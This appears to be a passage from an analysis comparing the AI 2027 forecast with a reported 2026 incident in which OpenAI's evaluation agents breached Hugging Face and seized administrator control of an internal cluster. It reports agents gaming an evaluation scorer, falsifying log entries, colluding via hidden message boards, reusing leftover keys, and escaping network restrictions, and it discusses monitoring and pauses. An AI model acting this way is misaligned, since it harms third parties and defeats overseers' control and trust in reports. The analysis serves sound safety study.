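At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

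The cluster takeover in the last row is the closest real event to what Dean tried to forecast. OpenAI treats it as separate from the Hugging Face attack because it happened in another evaluation run, with a different internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. The agents in that run found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. From there they took control of the cluster and obtained credentials for the systems that store OpenAI's secrets and manage its cloud accounts. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet.

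Dean estimated that OpenBrain's best AI would have a 1% chance of partial subversion in December 2026 if it tried. He worded partial subversion in two ways, and the July event fits the looser wording because for a time nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were running. It is a borderline case under the stricter wording, which requires that people can't regain control without shutting the machines down. Within hours, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, but they also began a full rebuild of the cluster.

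The cluster was part of the environment in which OpenAI runs its research agents, and the company describes agents taking credentials, code and data, but not copies of their own weights. The cluster's defences may have been well below the SL4 standard in Dean's poll. Even so, something this close to partial subversion happened five months before the month he gave a 1% chance. Either his early estimates were too low or real companies protect their internal machines less well than OpenBrain does.

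### Why the agents did it

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

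To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of a break-in. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they generated.

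OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as cheating by looking for solutions. Fortune (2026) likewise reports that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers, and that a Hugging Face employee who worked on its investigation thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR and Redwood base their reading on the agents' own messages and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. This is good evidence, but the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it and say those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the investigators' report. Their remit did not include the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, so only OpenAI's account covers the event most like the one in AI 2027.

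On either reading, these agents differed from Agent-4. They were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the evidence suggests a plan beyond that. They reasoned in text that investigators could read, and they often described plainly what they were doing.

The attack makes Kokotajlo and Lifland's claim that Agent-4's copies would put the collective first look more plausible. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that it was outside their tasks and unethical, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. However, OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, and the agents sometimes came into conflict over shared resources.

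The agents also tried to falsify the record. At least a fifth of those in the transcripts showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the investigators' finding of altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, unless the company means a different set of logs. In the later AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 also alters its logs, but to deceive people.

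### Warnings that people missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Agents continued to use the board in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the run needn't stop |
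| 4 to 5 July | Heavy activity by the agents made the package service unavailable, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 to 8 July | Cyber evaluations resumed, and within a day agents were back on the internet with a new message board | Nothing until 19 July |

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July.

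Hugging Face found the attack first. On 16 July it disclosed that it had caught and contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July the agents taking over OpenAI's research cluster set off an internal alarm. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and two matched credentials Hugging Face had already replaced.

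In AI 2027, OpenBrain has to detect an extremely careful AI. OpenAI's agents crashed a server, and the company still restarted the tests three days later. Harms predicted that early incidents would be clumsy and that companies would underrate them, and the events of the first half of July fit that prediction well.

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, and it aims to cover every workload where a model can use tools. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made this claim in hindsight, knowing what to look for. The new procedure for severe alerts may matter more. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and it is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

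Both companies also used AI to help with security. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model, to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events because the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. GLM 5.2 came from a different developer than the attacking models, which makes it similar to the independent second AI that Buterin's argument requires.

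OpenAI has used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for flaws. It plans to have them test its research environments regularly, moving towards continuous automated attacks on its own systems and faster repairs. This is a large part of the job that OpenBrain gives Agent-4 in the scenario. A break-in prompted both companies to do this, but OpenBrain feared Chinese hackers, whereas the intruders at OpenAI were its own models. OpenAI insists on several independent layers of control, so that its security doesn't depend on any single one. It hasn't disclosed whether an AI may install a patch without a person's approval, or whether the models that look for flaws will be from the same family as those they guard against.

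### Stopping the models

OpenAI could still switch its agents off. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July staff found one more version still running and stopped it. OpenAI doesn't describe any agent resisting.

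Cutting off the message board resembles OpenBrain's first move in the slowdown ending, when it locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share. OpenAI's experience suggests that such a lock might not last. OpenAI's repairs in early July closed the agents' first route, but two days after the package service came back, the agents had built a new message board. The keys that earlier agents left behind caused a similar problem, because a different model could use them after the original runs had ended.

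The longer pauses came in August and September. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning intended for deployed models for two weeks. The company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

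Around the same time, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This decision is less relevant to AI 2027 than the pauses, because a company can cancel a product and still use the model internally, and the Oversight Committee votes on internal use in October 2027.

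In the scenario, government members take part in the committee's vote, but OpenAI made its own decisions, with an internal safety group that advises its leaders and a board committee that oversees them. OpenAI also had far better evidence than OpenBrain, because another company's servers had been targeted and nobody had to infer from noise tests or probes that something was wrong. Harms doubted that catching an AI misbehaving would sway anyone but alignment researchers, but OpenAI's response is evidence against this.

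Competition didn't prevent the pauses either. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the leading American companies are only zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. But a pause set OpenAI back much less than it would OpenBrain. A two-week pause loses about 100 weeks of ordinary progress at OpenBrain's fiftyfold research speed, but only four weeks at twice the normal speed. And as far as outsiders know, OpenAI's network didn't depend on the models it was pausing, whereas OpenBrain would have had to replace the models guarding its network.

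The pauses were also temporary. AISI had a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to test by the beginning of December, so OpenAI had evidently resumed at least some work with its most capable models. Stopping, adding safeguards and continuing falls between the scenario's two endings. It is more than OpenBrain's chief executive proposes before the vote, but much less than what happens in the slowdown ending, where the company rebuilds from an older and more transparent model. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last one.

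### The authors' grades

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026 it revised the 65% figure to about 75%.

The 65% is an average across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, a figure unrelated to the July revision. The AI Futures Project considers this a worse guide because seven of the 15 are about computing power. Scores on a standard coding benchmark rose more slowly than predicted. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. In a later reply on Second Thoughts, a commenter who is apparently one of the graders says that revenue has since moved further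 ahead.

AI 2027 predicted that AI would speed up AI research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. The speed-up was behind schedule, mainly because the scenario's authors decided that they had overestimated it at the start. METR examined Anthropic's work from the inside between August and October, and Globaia summarises the finding as progress at about twice the pace. That would be close to the prediction if both figures measure the same thing, but METR's figure applies to well-specified tasks and may not extend to research as a whole.

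Either pace can be turned into dates by counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025.

| Pace | Point in the story that December 2026 matches | When Agent-4 would get the cybersecurity job |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | May 2026 | December 2028 |
| 75% | July 2026 | June 2028 |

These dates assume a constant pace. The authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so at 65% of the scenario's pace, they move the period from automated coding to superintelligence from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

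In the AI 2027 scenario, people still run OpenBrain's security in May or July 2026, and none of its agents has broken into anything. In reality, agents had by then taken administrator control of a cluster at the company that developed them. Incidents of this kind can therefore happen earlier than in the scenario even if overall progress is slower.

The published grades barely cover security. Only one security prediction, that Agent-1 would be a good hacker, received a comment. According to that comment, AIs seemed very strong at helping human hackers, but it was unclear how good they were on their own. The July attack resolved much of that uncertainty within months. The grades don't cover OpenBrain's security levels or its use of agents to guard and run its machines. Most of that couldn't have been graded yet, because in the scenario OpenBrain's agents take on their first security duty in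 February 2027.
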